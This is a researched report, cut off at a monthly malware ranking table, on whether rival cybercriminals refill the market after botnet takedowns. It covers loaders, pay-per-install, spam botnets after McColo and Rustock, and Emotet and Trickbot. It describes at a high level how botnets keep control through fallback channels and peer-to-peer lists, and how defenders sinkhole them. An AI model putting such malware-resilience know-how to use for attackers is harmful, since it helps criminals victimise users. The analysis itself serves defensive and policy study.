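# Displacement and niche refilling in cybercrime after botnet takedowns

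## What is a loader botnet, and what would show that rivals have taken its place?

A botnet is a network of malware-infected computers that one operator controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Operators use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic. Some also let customers pay to run programs of their choice on thousands of infected machines. They do this with a loader, which is malware that infects a machine and then installs other malware on it. A loader botnet is the set of machines running one operator's loader. Since 2008, police, courts, security companies and researchers have shut down many botnets, including loader botnets. Each takedown removes a supplier but leaves the customers and their money, so a rival may take over the business. The evidence on how often this happens is easy to misread without knowing how the trade works and what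 a takedown disables.

### From infection to payload

An attacker first has to get code running on someone else's computer, commonly through an email attachment, a web page that exploits a flaw in the visitor's browser, an infected USB stick, or a free program with malware bundled into it. This code can be small, since it only has to download the rest of the malware. Upatre, a loader of the mid-2010s, had no other purpose. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) tracked Upatre and two other malware operations through a year of download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products. They describe Dyre, a financial fraud trojan, as depending on Upatre to get onto its victims' machines.

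Once it runs, a loader contacts servers that its operator controls, collects a list of download addresses, fetches and runs the programs it finds there, and reports back that the installation worked. The operator uses these reports to keep count of installations. In pay-per-install, the classic form of the trade, customers supply their malware, choose the countries they want, and pay for each machine that runs it.

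The best inside view of this market is still an old one. Caballero, Grier and colleagues, in *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, infiltrated four services between August 2010 and February 2011 by writing programs that imitated the services' own loaders and asked for malware from 15 countries. They collected more than a million downloads, which came to 9,153 distinct files. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the US and Britain and as little as $7 or $8 in the cheapest markets, mostly in Asia. The services often infected nobody themselves. They paid suppliers, whom they called affiliates, for each machine on which the supplier installed the service's loader. (Ransomware groups use the same word for their customers, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

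The customer's payload earns the money. In 2010 that mostly meant spam, fraudulent clicks on adverts, fake antivirus software and stolen bank logins. Later payloads included ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ife and colleagues found that Dorkbot, a worm that also worked as a loader, installed the TeslaCrypt ransomware in 2015 and 2016. One machine can host several payloads at once. When Caballero and colleagues ran a single loader in a contained laboratory network, the machine picked up spam bots, credential stealers and a competing service's loaders in under ten minutes.

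Of the 20 malware families that the security company FireEye ranked as most widespread in the spring of 2010, 12 turned up among the files that the four services were distributing. Demand for the services was therefore broad, and it came from the criminals behind the most successful malware of the day. Of the 20 families that the researchers collected most often, 7 came through more than one service. Three of those seven were kits that many independent criminals could buy, so they are weak evidence that any one customer used several services. The other four suggest that customers already had a second service before anyone shut down the first, though the evidence is thin. Some suppliers also bought infections from one service to resell to another at a higher price.

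The trade continued in roughly this form. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* describes SmokeLoader, a loader that police took down in 2024, as a pay-per-install botnet run by somebody using the name "Superstar". Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a coalition of police forces took offline another piece of malware that its makers offered to other criminals as a service.

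### What each kind of takedown leaves behind

Sinkholing means redirecting the traffic of infected machines to servers that defenders control. Usually the malware contacts its operator through a domain name, so defenders get a court order to take over that name, and the infected machines then connect to the defenders' servers instead.

The action against Sality on 31 August 2026 had to work differently, because Sality had no central server. It was a peer-to-peer botnet, active since 2003, in which infected machines passed instructions to one another. *Peer Pressure* (2026), by CrowdStrike, the security company that carried out the operation, explains the method. Every Sality machine kept a list of "super peers", infected machines that others could reach from the open internet. It checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online and eventually dropped those that failed to answer. It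 accepted any machine that used the protocol correctly as a peer, without checking who controlled it. The defenders therefore joined the network, invalidated the genuine entries in the lists and inserted their own sinkholes. They could not contact machines behind firewalls directly, so they waited for those machines to call in during a routine check and then emptied their lists. Meanwhile, police in several countries took down the web addresses that held Sality's payloads.

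The takedown cut more than 15,000 machines off from the operator, but according to CrowdStrike, malware already on those machines stays active until somebody removes it. For the previous eight years the main payload had been a program that watches the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and swaps in the operator's own, so a copy installed in July could presumably keep diverting payments in September. The machines' owners have to remove the malware themselves, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, is trying to reach them through internet providers. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, lists domain seizures in four countries but no arrests. The Record, in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, describes the operators as suspected Russians.

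Seizing servers, or persuading a hosting company to switch them off, breaks the control channel at the server end. The infected machines, the source code and the people behind the botnet remain, and if the malware carries a list of back-up addresses, the operator may reconnect within days. Dorkbot's network activity dropped sharply after a combined sinkholing and seizure in December 2015 but soon recovered, and Ife and colleagues suspect that its operators had servers in reserve. Seizure is also one of the few kinds of takedown that can reach a botnet's customers. Police found SmokeLoader's customers in a seized database and later detained several of them.

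An arrest removes a person's skill and contacts, but it leaves the infections in place, and the servers too unless police seize them the same day. Colleagues who are still free can carry on. Police arrested one operator of the banking trojan Dridex in August 2015 and sinkholed its servers that autumn, yet the number of servers delivering Dridex grew throughout the sinkholing. One explanation Ife and colleagues offer is that the operation hit the servers that controlled infected machines but missed the separate ones that spread new copies.

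Remote uninstallation does the most to clean victims' machines. Defenders take over the control channel and order the malware to delete itself, as police did with Emotet in 2021. The operator then loses the whole stock of machines. Caballero and colleagues argue that even this may not last, because an operator with no machines left can buy new ones from a pay-per-install service. At their prices, replacing 15,000 machines (the size of Sality at the end) would have cost between about $105 and $2,700. Their argument is based on price, without a case in which an operator did this after a clean-up, and the prices are 15 years old. Still, the sums are small enough that money alone would rarely stop anyone. They conclude that pay-per-install services make good targets because there are far fewer of them than malware families, but that a service is easy to recreate, so police should concentrate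 on finding and arresting the people who run it.

### Four things that can happen next

After a takedown, the same operators may rebuild the service, or customers may move to rival suppliers. Operators or customers may also change their method, for example by buying stolen passwords instead of using loaders. Or the activity may fall and stay down. Most takedowns probably produce some mixture of these outcomes, and each takes different evidence to identify.

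An operator who rebuilds a botnet tends to leave technical evidence. Machines infected with Sality accept a payload only if it is signed with the operator's cryptographic key, so a revived network that used the same key would almost certainly belong to the same person, or to someone who had obtained the key from them. Customers moving to rivals are harder to detect. The obvious sign is a payload that used to arrive through one loader and now arrives through another, but some customers used several services all along, so an analyst has to show that deliveries through the second loader increased after the takedown.

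Changes of method are even harder to tie to a cause. In April 2016, five months after Russian police raided the group behind Dyre, Upatre switched from spreading through mail services to spreading through machine-generated Russian domain names. Ife and colleagues think the switch could well be an adaptation to the takedown, but five months is a long time in cybercrime, and the switch could easily have had other causes.

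Ordinary growth makes all of these signs harder to interpret, because a rival that was already expanding will be bigger after the takedown even if the takedown brought it no customers.

### What criminology found on the street

Criminologists have argued for decades over whether preventing a crime in one place only moves it elsewhere, an effect they call displacement. An offender who finds one opportunity closed may choose another place, time, target, method or kind of crime. Displacement can also involve different people, as when police arrest a drug dealer and a new dealer takes over the corner to serve the remaining buyers. This last form is the closest to what people fear after a botnet takedown.

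Guerette and Bowers (2017), in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, first published in 2009, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of the instances where it could be examined. In 27% of instances, according to *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, crime also fell in places or against targets that the project had not touched. Criminologists call this opposite effect a diffusion of benefits, and they attribute it to offenders who overestimate how far the new risk reaches or decide that the effort is no longer worth it.

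Total displacement is rare in this literature. Guerette and Bowers had enough data to compare losses with gains in 13 of the evaluations, and where crime moved to other places, less moved, on average, than was prevented. Of 33 studies in a 1993 review by Eck, three reported substantial displacement and the other 30 little or none. Of 55 studies in a 1994 review by Hesseling, 40% reported none. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) similarly found that displacement from police operations in small areas was far from inevitable, and that a spread of benefits seemed more likely.

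Applying the 26% to botnets would be a mistake. Nearly half of the checks that Guerette and Bowers counted were for crime moving to another place, and displacement appeared in 23% of those. It appeared more often in forms that evaluators seldom checked, such as a shift to another time (36%, from only 31 checks) or another target (33%). The guide adds that some displacement goes unnoticed, such as when offenders switch to internet fraud.

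The offenders differ as well. According to the same guide, displacement is more likely when offenders are motivated by money, commit crime as a career, and know of other opportunities close by. A loader's customers fit that description very well, and distance, which does much to hold back burglars, doesn't hinder them. Lack of trust may slow them, however. Caballero and colleagues note that customers had great difficulty verifying that a service installed only their malware on a machine. That gives buyers some reason to be wary of an unfamiliar seller. Still, the street evidence probably understates how readily such customers move to another service.

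### Measuring it

A simple way to put a figure on displacement is to divide what rivals gained by what the target lost, with both measured against the level that each would have reached had there been no takedown. With R for the rivals' combined activity and T for the target's, the displacement ratio is

$$D = \frac{R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{expected}}}{T_{\text{expected}} - T_{\text{after}}}$$

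The ratio is 0 if rivals replaced none of what the target lost and 1 if they replaced all of it. It can exceed 1 if rivals expand by more than the target shrinks. It can also be negative if the takedown scares rivals or their customers into doing less, which would be the online version of a diffusion of benefits.

Senders in an invented market send a total of 100 units of malicious email a month. Police shut down the largest sender, and the counts change as follows.

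| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Rival A | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| All others | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| A's share of the total | 20% | 48% | +28 points |

Suppose for now that every sender's volume would have stayed the same without the takedown. Rivals then gained 10 units against a loss of 60, a ratio of 10/60, or about 0.17. Five-sixths of the target's volume has gone, and total volume has halved.

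A monthly malware ranking would give a very different impression, because Rival A's share has more than doubled. A headline saying that A "has taken over" from the target would be accurate about the ranking but wrong about nearly everything else, since the jump in share comes almost entirely from the shrinking total. If nobody had reacted to the takedown, A and the others would both have stayed at 20, and A's share would have been even higher, at 50%. After any takedown of the market leader, some rival will top the ranking, however little it has grown.

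The ratio is only as good as the expected levels that go into it. With exactly the same counts after the takedown:

- If rivals had been growing by 10% over the period anyway, their expected level is 44, their gain is 6, and the ratio drops to 0.10.
- If they had been growing by 25%, their expected level is 50 and there was no displacement.
- If they had been shrinking by a quarter, their expected level is 30, their gain is 20, and the ratio is 0.33.
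- If rivals were steady but the target was already losing customers and would have sent only 30 units, the ratio is again 0.33, since there was less to replace.

Sality shows how much a botnet can shrink before its final takedown. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that Europol put Sality's peak at up to a million machines, whereas CrowdStrike isolated about 15,000. The two figures may not count the same thing, and some of the decline may not have been natural, because Europol had been helping to remove parts of the network since 2017. Still, treating the peak as the expected level would credit the August action with far too much of the decline.

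The ratio leaves out the target's own rebuilding, which needs separate treatment. Suppose that six months later the target is back at 45 units and its rivals have settled at a combined 45, which is 5 above their old level. The ratio is now 5/15, or 0.33, which suggests modest refilling. But total volume is 90 of the original 100 units. The target's 45 units and the rivals' gain of 5 make up 50 of the original 60, so 83% of the function has returned, nine-tenths of it through the original operator. Any ratio therefore needs a date and the target's level on that date.

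Security companies see only what their products detect, and the gaps can be large. Ife and colleagues had hoped to follow Dyre but found almost no trace of it in Symantec's records, though police considered it important enough to raid its operators in Moscow. The researchers also could not identify the family of about 96% of the files that Dridex installed during its busiest weeks in late 2015. Caballero and colleagues warn that an analyst can mistake a loader for the malware it installs during a test run, and so credit the wrong family with the infection. In such data, a payload that changes loaders can look like an old family disappearing and a new one appearing.

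Choosing the expected level is the hardest part. The crudest method extends the trend from before the takedown, which works badly for activity as erratic as Dorkbot's, which swung widely every few weeks without any police involvement. Criminologists who study street crime do better by comparing three areas: the one police targeted, the surrounding one into which crime might move, and a similar one far enough away to be unaffected. For a botnet, the rivals correspond to the surrounding area, since displaced customers would go to them, so they can't also serve as the unaffected comparison. A criminal market that resembles the target's but shares none of its customers is hard to find. Researchers who study denial-of-service attacks can estimate the expected level better than most, because they have long series of weekly counts to which they can fit statistical models. For loaders, analysts usually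 have only a few months of one company's detections and a ranking.

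## What happened after the spam and malware takedowns of 2008 to 2016?

Spam botnets are better documented than loaders because email providers and filtering companies were already counting spam messages. Their counts cover the first big test, in November 2008.

### McColo

McColo was a California hosting company whose customers included the operators of six major botnets. After the *Washington Post* investigated its customers, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off on 11 November 2008. The infected machines stayed infected but could no longer receive instructions, so they stopped sending spam. Estimates of the immediate fall in world spam ranged from 40% to 75%, according to iTnews' *Spam rates slashed as McColo shut down*.

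Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of incoming mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Ordinary mail stayed at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, while spam dropped sharply after the McColo cut-off and varied less from day to day. Clayton took the earlier swings as a sign that a few large senders had produced much of the spam.

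One of the provider's cruder filters, which rejected mail to addresses that didn't exist, had stopped 900,000 messages on some days before the cut-off. Afterwards it stopped about 50,000 a day. Rejections of mail from blacklisted senders also fell by more than spam as a whole. The apparent size of the drop therefore depended on where in the filtering chain spam was counted, which may explain part of the spread between 40% and 75%.

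Spam began to climb again about two weeks after the McColo takedown, and Martin (2009), in *Spam levels recover*, put the full recovery at four months. The figures come from Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), which drew on a filtering service that handled more than three billion connections a day. In the second half of March 2009, the weekly average matched its pre-takedown level. Growth had flattened over the summer and autumn of 2008, so that level is a reasonable estimate of what spam volume would have been without the takedown, and by that standard spam had fully recovered. But Google also recorded growth of about 1% a day in the first quarter of 2008, before the takedown, against 1.2% in the first quarter of 2009. If spam would have surged similarly in early 2009 anyway, its volume in March was still well below the expected level.

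MessageLabs, a filtering company that Symantec owned, reported near-normal spam levels earlier than Google did, according to TechSpot. It measured spam as a share of all email, which falls less than the volume of spam does and so gets back to near normal sooner. If 80 of every 100 emails are spam and a quarter of the spam disappears, the share only drops from 80% to 75%.

### Who sent the spam after McColo?

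Some of the returning spam came from operators who rebuilt their botnets. Mega-D's operators worked for three weeks on new control servers, eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* reported, and in January 2009 their botnet was sending 58.3% of all spam, according to Help Net Security's *Top 10 botnets and their impact*. Rustock also recovered and had about 130,000 machines, compared with 150,000 the previous April, Computerwoche reported. Srizbi, the largest botnet of the time, did not recover. Matt Sergeant of MessageLabs told eWeek that its software was badly prepared for losing its servers. He told ITBusiness.ca that Srizbi's operators were likely behind a new botnet, Xarvester, which built its email headers the same way Srizbi did.

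Customers also moved to other botnets. Joe Stewart of the security company SecureWorks, who identified each botnet by quirks in how its software sent mail, found that Cutwail sent more spam shortly after the cut-off, which had barely touched it. Cutwail probably picked up customers from other botnets, according to SecureWorks's census, which Sophos publishes. Donbot is a better example because the content of its spam changed too. It had mailed only Russian recipients, but by early 2009 it was "spamming for everything under the sun", as Stewart put it in ITBusiness.ca's *Botnet saga*. A botnet that suddenly advertises many more products has probably found new customers.

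Sergeant said that Mega-D had also taken over Srizbi's customers, so its 58.3% share of spam reflects both rebuilding and displacement, and the figures don't separate the two. Total spam was also still below its old level by Google's count. The analysts inferred customers' movements from spam volume and content, and even their estimates of botnet size differed widely. SecureWorks put Cutwail at 175,000 machines, while MessageLabs counted more than a million active internet addresses.

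Nor did the biggest replacement last. By the end of 2009 Mega-D had shrunk from several hundred thousand machines to fewer than 100,000.

### Smaller effects in 2009 and 2010

Internet companies cut off two more rogue hosts in 2009, with less effect. Spam rebounded in under a month after 3FN went offline and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Real Host, a Latvian company, was believed to house Cutwail's servers. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) puts the initial drop at 38%. Operators had probably learned from McColo. Stewart told eWeek that Rustock seemed to be relying more on domain names and less on fixed server addresses, and an operator can point a domain name at a new server in minutes.

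Defenders then went after the botnets themselves. They cut off Mega-D on 4 November 2009, and nine days later it was sending again from a different set of machines, though it produced only 4% to 5% of spam. This fits Caballero and colleagues' argument that operators can buy replacement machines, although Mega-D's operators may already have controlled the second set.

The takedown of Waledac in early 2010 had little noticeable effect. In Microsoft's *What do my stats say on Waledac’s takedown?* (2010), an analyst noticed that Rustock's traffic had dipped at about the same time and wondered whether the two botnets were connected. The dip turned out to be the result of a script failure on 23 February, and every botnet in the data showed a similar one.

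Google concluded that when one botnet goes offline, spammers "simply buy, rent, or deploy another". This is plausible, but Google based it on total spam, which was 12% lower in the first quarter of 2010 than in the previous quarter and 6% higher than a year earlier. Google also suggested that a wave of virus-laden email in late 2009 had infected many new machines. If so, botnets were growing for reasons unrelated to the takedowns.

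### Rustock, March 2011

Rustock survived the McColo shutdown and by the end of 2010 was by far the largest spam botnet, sending about 44.1 billion emails a day, up to 47.5% of all spam (SecurityWeek, 2011). By March 2011 its output had already fallen by more than two-thirds, to at most 13.82 billion a day, before it was taken down.

Dozens of the Rustock botnet's control servers went silent almost simultaneously on 16 March 2011, as Krebs on Security (2011) reported that day. Microsoft and US law enforcement had shut them down. World spam fell from about 52 billion emails a day to about 33 billion within a week, according to eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011). Symantec's figures for the first days differ. Its press release, *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011), compares 15 March with 17 March, while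 Nisbet (2011), a Symantec analyst, gives a 12% fall from the 16th to the 17th. The servers stopped on the morning of the 16th, US Eastern time, so spam had probably already fallen by the start of Nisbet's comparison.

Symantec said that other botnets had stepped up "to take advantage of the gap in the market" and that Bagle was now the most active. Bagle had certainly grown, since it was not in the top ten at the end of 2010, but its rise to first place is weak evidence of displacement, as the invented market in the previous section illustrates. If every other sender had stayed at its old level, losing Rustock's 13.8 billion emails a day would have left about 38 billion, but the actual figure in the first week was 33 billion. The other senders together therefore seem to have sent less than before, which puts the displacement ratio for that week at zero or below. Daily spam counts are noisy,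 and the starting figure of 52 billion may have come from an unusually busy day, so I wouldn't conclude that the ratio was truly negative.

Silicon UK reported that spam fell by only about 2% in March as a whole and attributed this to other botnets making up the difference. Such a small decline is hard to reconcile with a drop of a third in the middle of the month, unless spam had been rising since February. The 2% may instead refer to spam's share of all email, the measure MessageLabs had used to report the recovery after McColo.

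Some of Rustock's large rivals did not take first place after its takedown. A SecureWorks list from Rustock's last period, as summarised by Professional Security, put Cutwail at 100,000 machines, Lethic at 75,000, Grum at 65,000 and Festi at 60,000. The summary does not include Bagle, which led afterwards. A rival's size before a takedown was evidently a poor guide to which botnet would lead next.

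There was also little sign of rebuilding. Microsoft (2011) counted 1,601,619 infected internet addresses in the week after the Rustock takedown and 702,860 by mid-June, a drop of 56%, and reported a much faster decline than Waledac's. The drop was 69% in India but 35% in the US. Rustock had gone quiet once before, over the 2010 holidays, and had returned within days at full strength.

### A statistical model of twelve takedowns

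The conclusions of case histories like these depend on which weeks an analyst compares. *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, tries to avoid this problem by using ten years of data, from 2005 to 2014. The data came from a spam trap, an internet domain whose addresses nobody had ever used, so everything sent there was spam. The trap received 127 billion messages from 440 million internet addresses, and the researchers traced senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries.

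For each provider $i$ and week $t$ they calculated what they call wickedness, the number of addresses sending spam divided by the number of customers:

$$W_i(t) = \frac{A_i(t)}{C_i(t)}$$

Ife and colleagues later described this as total spam per provider, but it is a concentration of sending machines. The model predicts each week's value from the previous week's, adding factors such as national income and the provider's position in the internet's structure. It then adds a switch for each takedown:

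$$\ln W_i(t) = \beta_0 \ln W_i(t-1) + \text{other factors} + \sum_k \sum_{j=0}^{6} \beta_{kj} B_k(t-j)$$

$B_k(t-j)$ is 1 if takedown $k$ happened $j$ weeks ago and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_{kj}$ therefore captures anything unusual about that week, given the week before. A takedown's cumulative effect is a proportional change of $e^{\sum_j \beta_{kj}} - 1$. Edwards and colleagues treated statistically insignificant coefficients as zero and found no significant effects beyond six weeks.

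| Takedown | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, Nov 2008 | Cut communications | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa, Dec 2009 | Took over control servers | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac, Mar 2010 | Cut communications | not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com, Oct 2010 | Closed itself | not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab, Oct 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, Mar 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
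| Coreflood, Apr 2011 | Cut communications | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos, Sep 2011 | Cut communications | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos variant, Apr 2012 | Cut communications | not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp, Jun 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum, Jul 2012 | Cut communications | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, Jan 2013 | Cut communications | −21.7% | +113.8% |

Wickedness fell in the first week after six of the twelve takedowns, and was lower after six weeks in only three cases. The two substantial falls followed the only two seizures in the list, Bredolab and Rustock. The common claim that seizures last longest is based on these two cases, which are weak evidence. Both seizures also happened around December 2010, when the model detects the start of a general decline in spam. Edwards and colleagues think that better filtering, and later Visa's tighter rules for the merchants who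 took spammers' payments, probably did more than takedowns to cause the decline. The figures for Bredolab, Coreflood and Grum also include some of the effect of the preceding takedown. Coreflood came four weeks after Rustock, and its combined figure is a 13.8% rise, so even Rustock's improvement may have been gone by June.

In the McColo row, the model shows a rise of 44.6%, yet six weeks after the cut-off Google and everyone else still saw far less spam than before. The discrepancy may be partly because the model counts machines rather than messages. The abstract of *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also reports that the number of spam sources kept rising, although 87% of spam-sending regions saw reductions. But Edwards and colleagues got essentially the same results when they used messages per customer. I suspect their reliance on a single spam trap matters more. They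 acknowledge that the trap may reflect only a few unsophisticated gangs, and after mid-2012 its trend diverged from that of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, which makes the Grum and Virut rows less reliable.

Edwards and colleagues also ran the model separately for each region and found that the same takedown could precede a fall in one place and a rise in another. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, wickedness was down in South America and up elsewhere. The Bredolab takedown looks like a success worldwide, but wickedness nearly doubled in the Czech Republic afterward. Edwards and colleagues raise the possibility that operators who lose machines in one region look for new ones in another, which would be geographic displacement. They do not claim to have shown this, and random variation is a serious alternative explanation, since wickedness at one Pakistani provider rose more than 800-fold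 in a single week. The model also does not identify who controlled the sending machines, so a rise after six weeks could be due to the old operator, a rival or neither.

### Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre, 2015–16

Tracking the malware avoids part of this problem. Ife and colleagues used their Symantec download records from every Thursday between 1 October 2015 and 29 September 2016, a total of 81.5 million downloads. Each record linked a file to the server it came from and the program that fetched it. The researchers labelled the files by malware family, using antivirus results collected three to four years later to give security companies time to identify the malware. They then counted the servers, files and downloads belonging to each of the three operations each week.

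Dridex grew during the sinkholing campaign, which ran from 9 October to 8 December, and continued to grow overall until the end of February. Its use of servers in the United States and Britain, the two countries leading the campaign, also rose. Ife and colleagues suggest defiance, a criminologist's term for offenders who respond to a punishment they think unfair by offending more. They also accept that the operators may just have been recovering what they had lost. The data include only two sampled days before the campaign, both after the August arrest and an earlier sinkholing by Britain's National Crime Agency. Without a normal period for comparison, ordinary growth is just as good an explanation. Activity declined from March onwards, which the researchers could not explain.

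In the months around the takedown of 3 December, Dorkbot's operators moved its main traffic from a German server to one in Poland, then to France and the Netherlands. The move to Poland came on 12 November, three weeks before the takedown, which suggests that they changed servers out of habit rather than in response to the police. Network activity fell briefly, but the number of Dorkbot downloads hardly changed. The only lasting difference was that fewer other malware families delivered Dorkbot afterwards.

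Upatre had the clearest decline. Its downloads and servers peaked on 12 November, six days before the raid on the operators of Dyre, its main payload, and then dropped rapidly until Christmas. The police had not targeted Upatre, which spread mostly through email attachments, and the researchers could not establish why the raid would reduce its downloads. Perhaps the two operations shared people or servers. Or Upatre may have lost its main customer, which would mean that removing demand can shrink a supplier. Upatre's later deliveries loosely fit that idea. Malware made up 23% of the files it installed on 12 November and 3% in late January, when most of the rest was unwanted but less harmful software such as adware. An earlier study by the same team also found a sudden worldwide drop in malicious downloads at about the time of the raid. Only the timing links that drop to the raid, but if the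 raid caused it, rivals did not fill the gap at once.

Ife and colleagues say they can only speculate about causes, since the police published little about which servers they hit. They also warn that the botnets police choose to attack may differ from the rest. A larger limitation for studying refilling is that they followed three targeted families and not the market around them. Their method could detect an operator moving between servers, but not a different operator taking over the work.

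## Who took over when Emotet was shut down in 2021?

Trickbot appeared in 2016, the year after Russian police raided the group behind Dyre, and Recorded Future's *The Business of Fraud* (2021) describes it as Dyre's successor. Its operators first used it to steal online banking logins and later turned it into a loader. Emotet, which dates from 2014, developed the same way. By 2020 they were two of the most widespread malware families in the world, and each regularly installed the other. Microsoft and its partners attacked Trickbot in October 2020, police seized Emotet three months later, and Trickbot's operators brought Emotet back in November 2021.

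### How Emotet and Trickbot served each other

Emotet spread mainly by email, through links or Office documents containing malicious macros (small programs that run inside a document). Wolff explains in *Emotet and Trickbot* that one of its modules copied part of each message in a victim's inbox so that later emails could quote a real conversation and pose as a reply. Its customers included large criminal groups, and the malware they paid to install included Trickbot and the Ryuk ransomware, according to a statement in Vumetric's *Emotet Takedown Disrupts Vast Criminal Infrastructure; NetWalker Site Offline* (2021). Sophos' *Emotet takedown* repeats a 2019 list of malware that routinely followed an Emotet infection: seven families that steal credentials, including Trickbot, Qakbot (also called Qbot), Dridex and IcedID, and three kinds of ransomware.

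Researchers had long suspected that Trickbot's group was among Emotet's largest customers, according to *TrickBot operators slowly abandon the botnet and replace it with Emotet* (2022). Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* dates the close cooperation between Emotet, Trickbot and the Ryuk group to mid-2018. Emotet could remain unnoticed on a machine for weeks or months before it installed Trickbot, which could lead to a ransomware attack. In 2020 attackers used Trickbot to collect data from the systems of Universal Health Services, a US hospital company, and then deliver Ryuk. The company put its losses at $67 million, as Check Point's *February 2021's Most Wanted Malware* (2021) reports.

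A ransomware group at the end of such a chain might never deal with Emotet's operators. If it got its machines from Trickbot, losing Emotet would hurt it only when Trickbot ran short of them.

### The action against Trickbot

Microsoft feared that criminals would use Trickbot to disrupt the 2020 US presidential election. It obtained a court order, worked with telecommunications companies to disable Trickbot's control servers, and took down replacements almost as soon as they came online. Wolff writes that most of the critical infrastructure was out of action by 18 October. US Cyber Command and a financial industry information-sharing body also took part, according to Dark Reading's *Trickbot Comes Up With a New Set of Tricks*.

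Trickbot was working again within a few weeks. Haas, of the email security company Cofense, attributes this to a backup way for infected machines to find their control servers. Arete explains that this fallback used EmerDNS, a domain name service that runs on a blockchain and that police can't take over. The operators set up new servers, used the fallback to send the new addresses to infected machines, and ran new spam campaigns. According to Recorded Future, the operators split their infrastructure into two branches in early 2021, one for customers and one for their own operations, probably so that losing the busier branch wouldn't stop them.

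Estimates of how fast Trickbot recovered differ. The security company ESET (2021), which counts what its products detect, saw a "huge setback" in late 2020 and thought that Trickbot had mostly recovered by the following April. Yet Check Point's *December 2020's Most Wanted Malware* (2021) ranked Trickbot among the three most common malware families only two months after the action against it. In both accounts Trickbot rebuilt, and the simplest explanation came from an ESET analyst, Jakub Tomanek, who said that nobody had caught the operators.

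Arete also saw Emotet delivering IcedID and Qakbot in its last months. This could be a sign of displacement, if Emotet's operators had found other buyers while Trickbot was weak. But the evidence is thin, because both payloads were already on the 2019 list of what Emotet delivered.

### The seizure of Emotet

Emotet ran on several hundred servers and consisted of three smaller botnets. Police had to take over all three without the operators noticing, according to ESET. They did so on 26 January 2021, and Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) credits authorities in eight countries. Police sinkholed the infected machines and replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a harmless file, according to *Emotet botnet goes offline as cops seize servers* (2021). They also arrested operators in Ukraine, two by ESET's count. After using the next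 three months to investigate, they uninstalled Emotet from the infected machines on 25 April. VMware's *Death of Emotet* reports that Emotet controlled more than a million machines, and Trend Micro's *Emotet One Month After the Takedown* cites a US Justice Department figure of more than 1.6 million victims.

The operators had lost their servers, the infected machines and some of their people, and Emotet had no fallback channel like Trickbot's. Arete expected at least five or six weeks of disruption. Haas expected a break of at least a few months, followed by a rebuild with help from Trickbot's operators or others. Intel 471's *Emotet takedown is not like the Trickbot takedown* (2021) described the same risk the day after the seizure, since many of the infected machines also carried Trickbot or Qakbot, which criminals still controlled. Spamhaus also warned owners about this other malware,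 because removing Emotet left it in place.

Emotet had also been quieter than usual before the police takedown. In Check Point's index, it dropped from first place to fifth in November 2020, without any takedown, and returned to first in December. VMware's sensors recorded a fall in its traffic from the first week of January. Haas notes that the operators often took long breaks to improve their software. Some of the drop after the seizure might therefore have happened anyway, at least for a while.

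### What the figures on successors measured

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Q1 2021* (2021) named IcedID, Dridex, Qakbot and Trickbot as botnets whose operators had "rushed to fill the void" left by Emotet. Its analysts wrote that these botnets had sent large volumes of malicious email but gave no count. The report's headline figure is a 24% rise in newly observed control servers, from 1,337 in the last quarter of 2020 to 1,660 in the first quarter of 2021.

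This figure counts servers, so it is a poor guide to how much malware anyone delivered. Emotet itself had the most new servers in the quarter, because Spamhaus had been helping police find them. Another 70 of the 323 extra servers belonged to two infostealers that Spamhaus was seeing for the first time. Because the increase includes Emotet's own servers, it can't show that rivals replaced Emotet.

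PhishLabs (2021), which tracks malicious email, attributed 22% of all reported malware in early 2021 to Trickbot, 19% to ZLoader (a loader descended from the Zeus banking trojan) and 10% to BazarLoader, a newer loader often used alongside Trickbot. It also reported that Emotet, Trickbot and ZLoader together made up 78% of loader volume in 2020. That figure predates the takedown and includes Emotet, so it doesn't show who took over, and it can't be compared with the 2021 shares because it covers only loaders.

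Both figures also mostly cover the time before the seizure. The Trickbot figure is for January, which was almost over by then, and the ZLoader figure is for 1 January to 8 February, a period about two-thirds over. PhishLabs saw a marked rise in ZLoader in early February, and BazarLoader had started growing in late 2020, before the police action against Emotet. These findings don't show whether total volume recovered. PhishLabs expected attention to turn to competitors only if Emotet stayed inactive.

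Check Point publishes a monthly ranking based on reach, meaning the percentage of organisations that each malware family affected.

| Month | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Emotet 7% | Trickbot 4% | Formbook 4% |
| January 2021 | Emotet 6% | Phorpiex 4% | Trickbot 4% |
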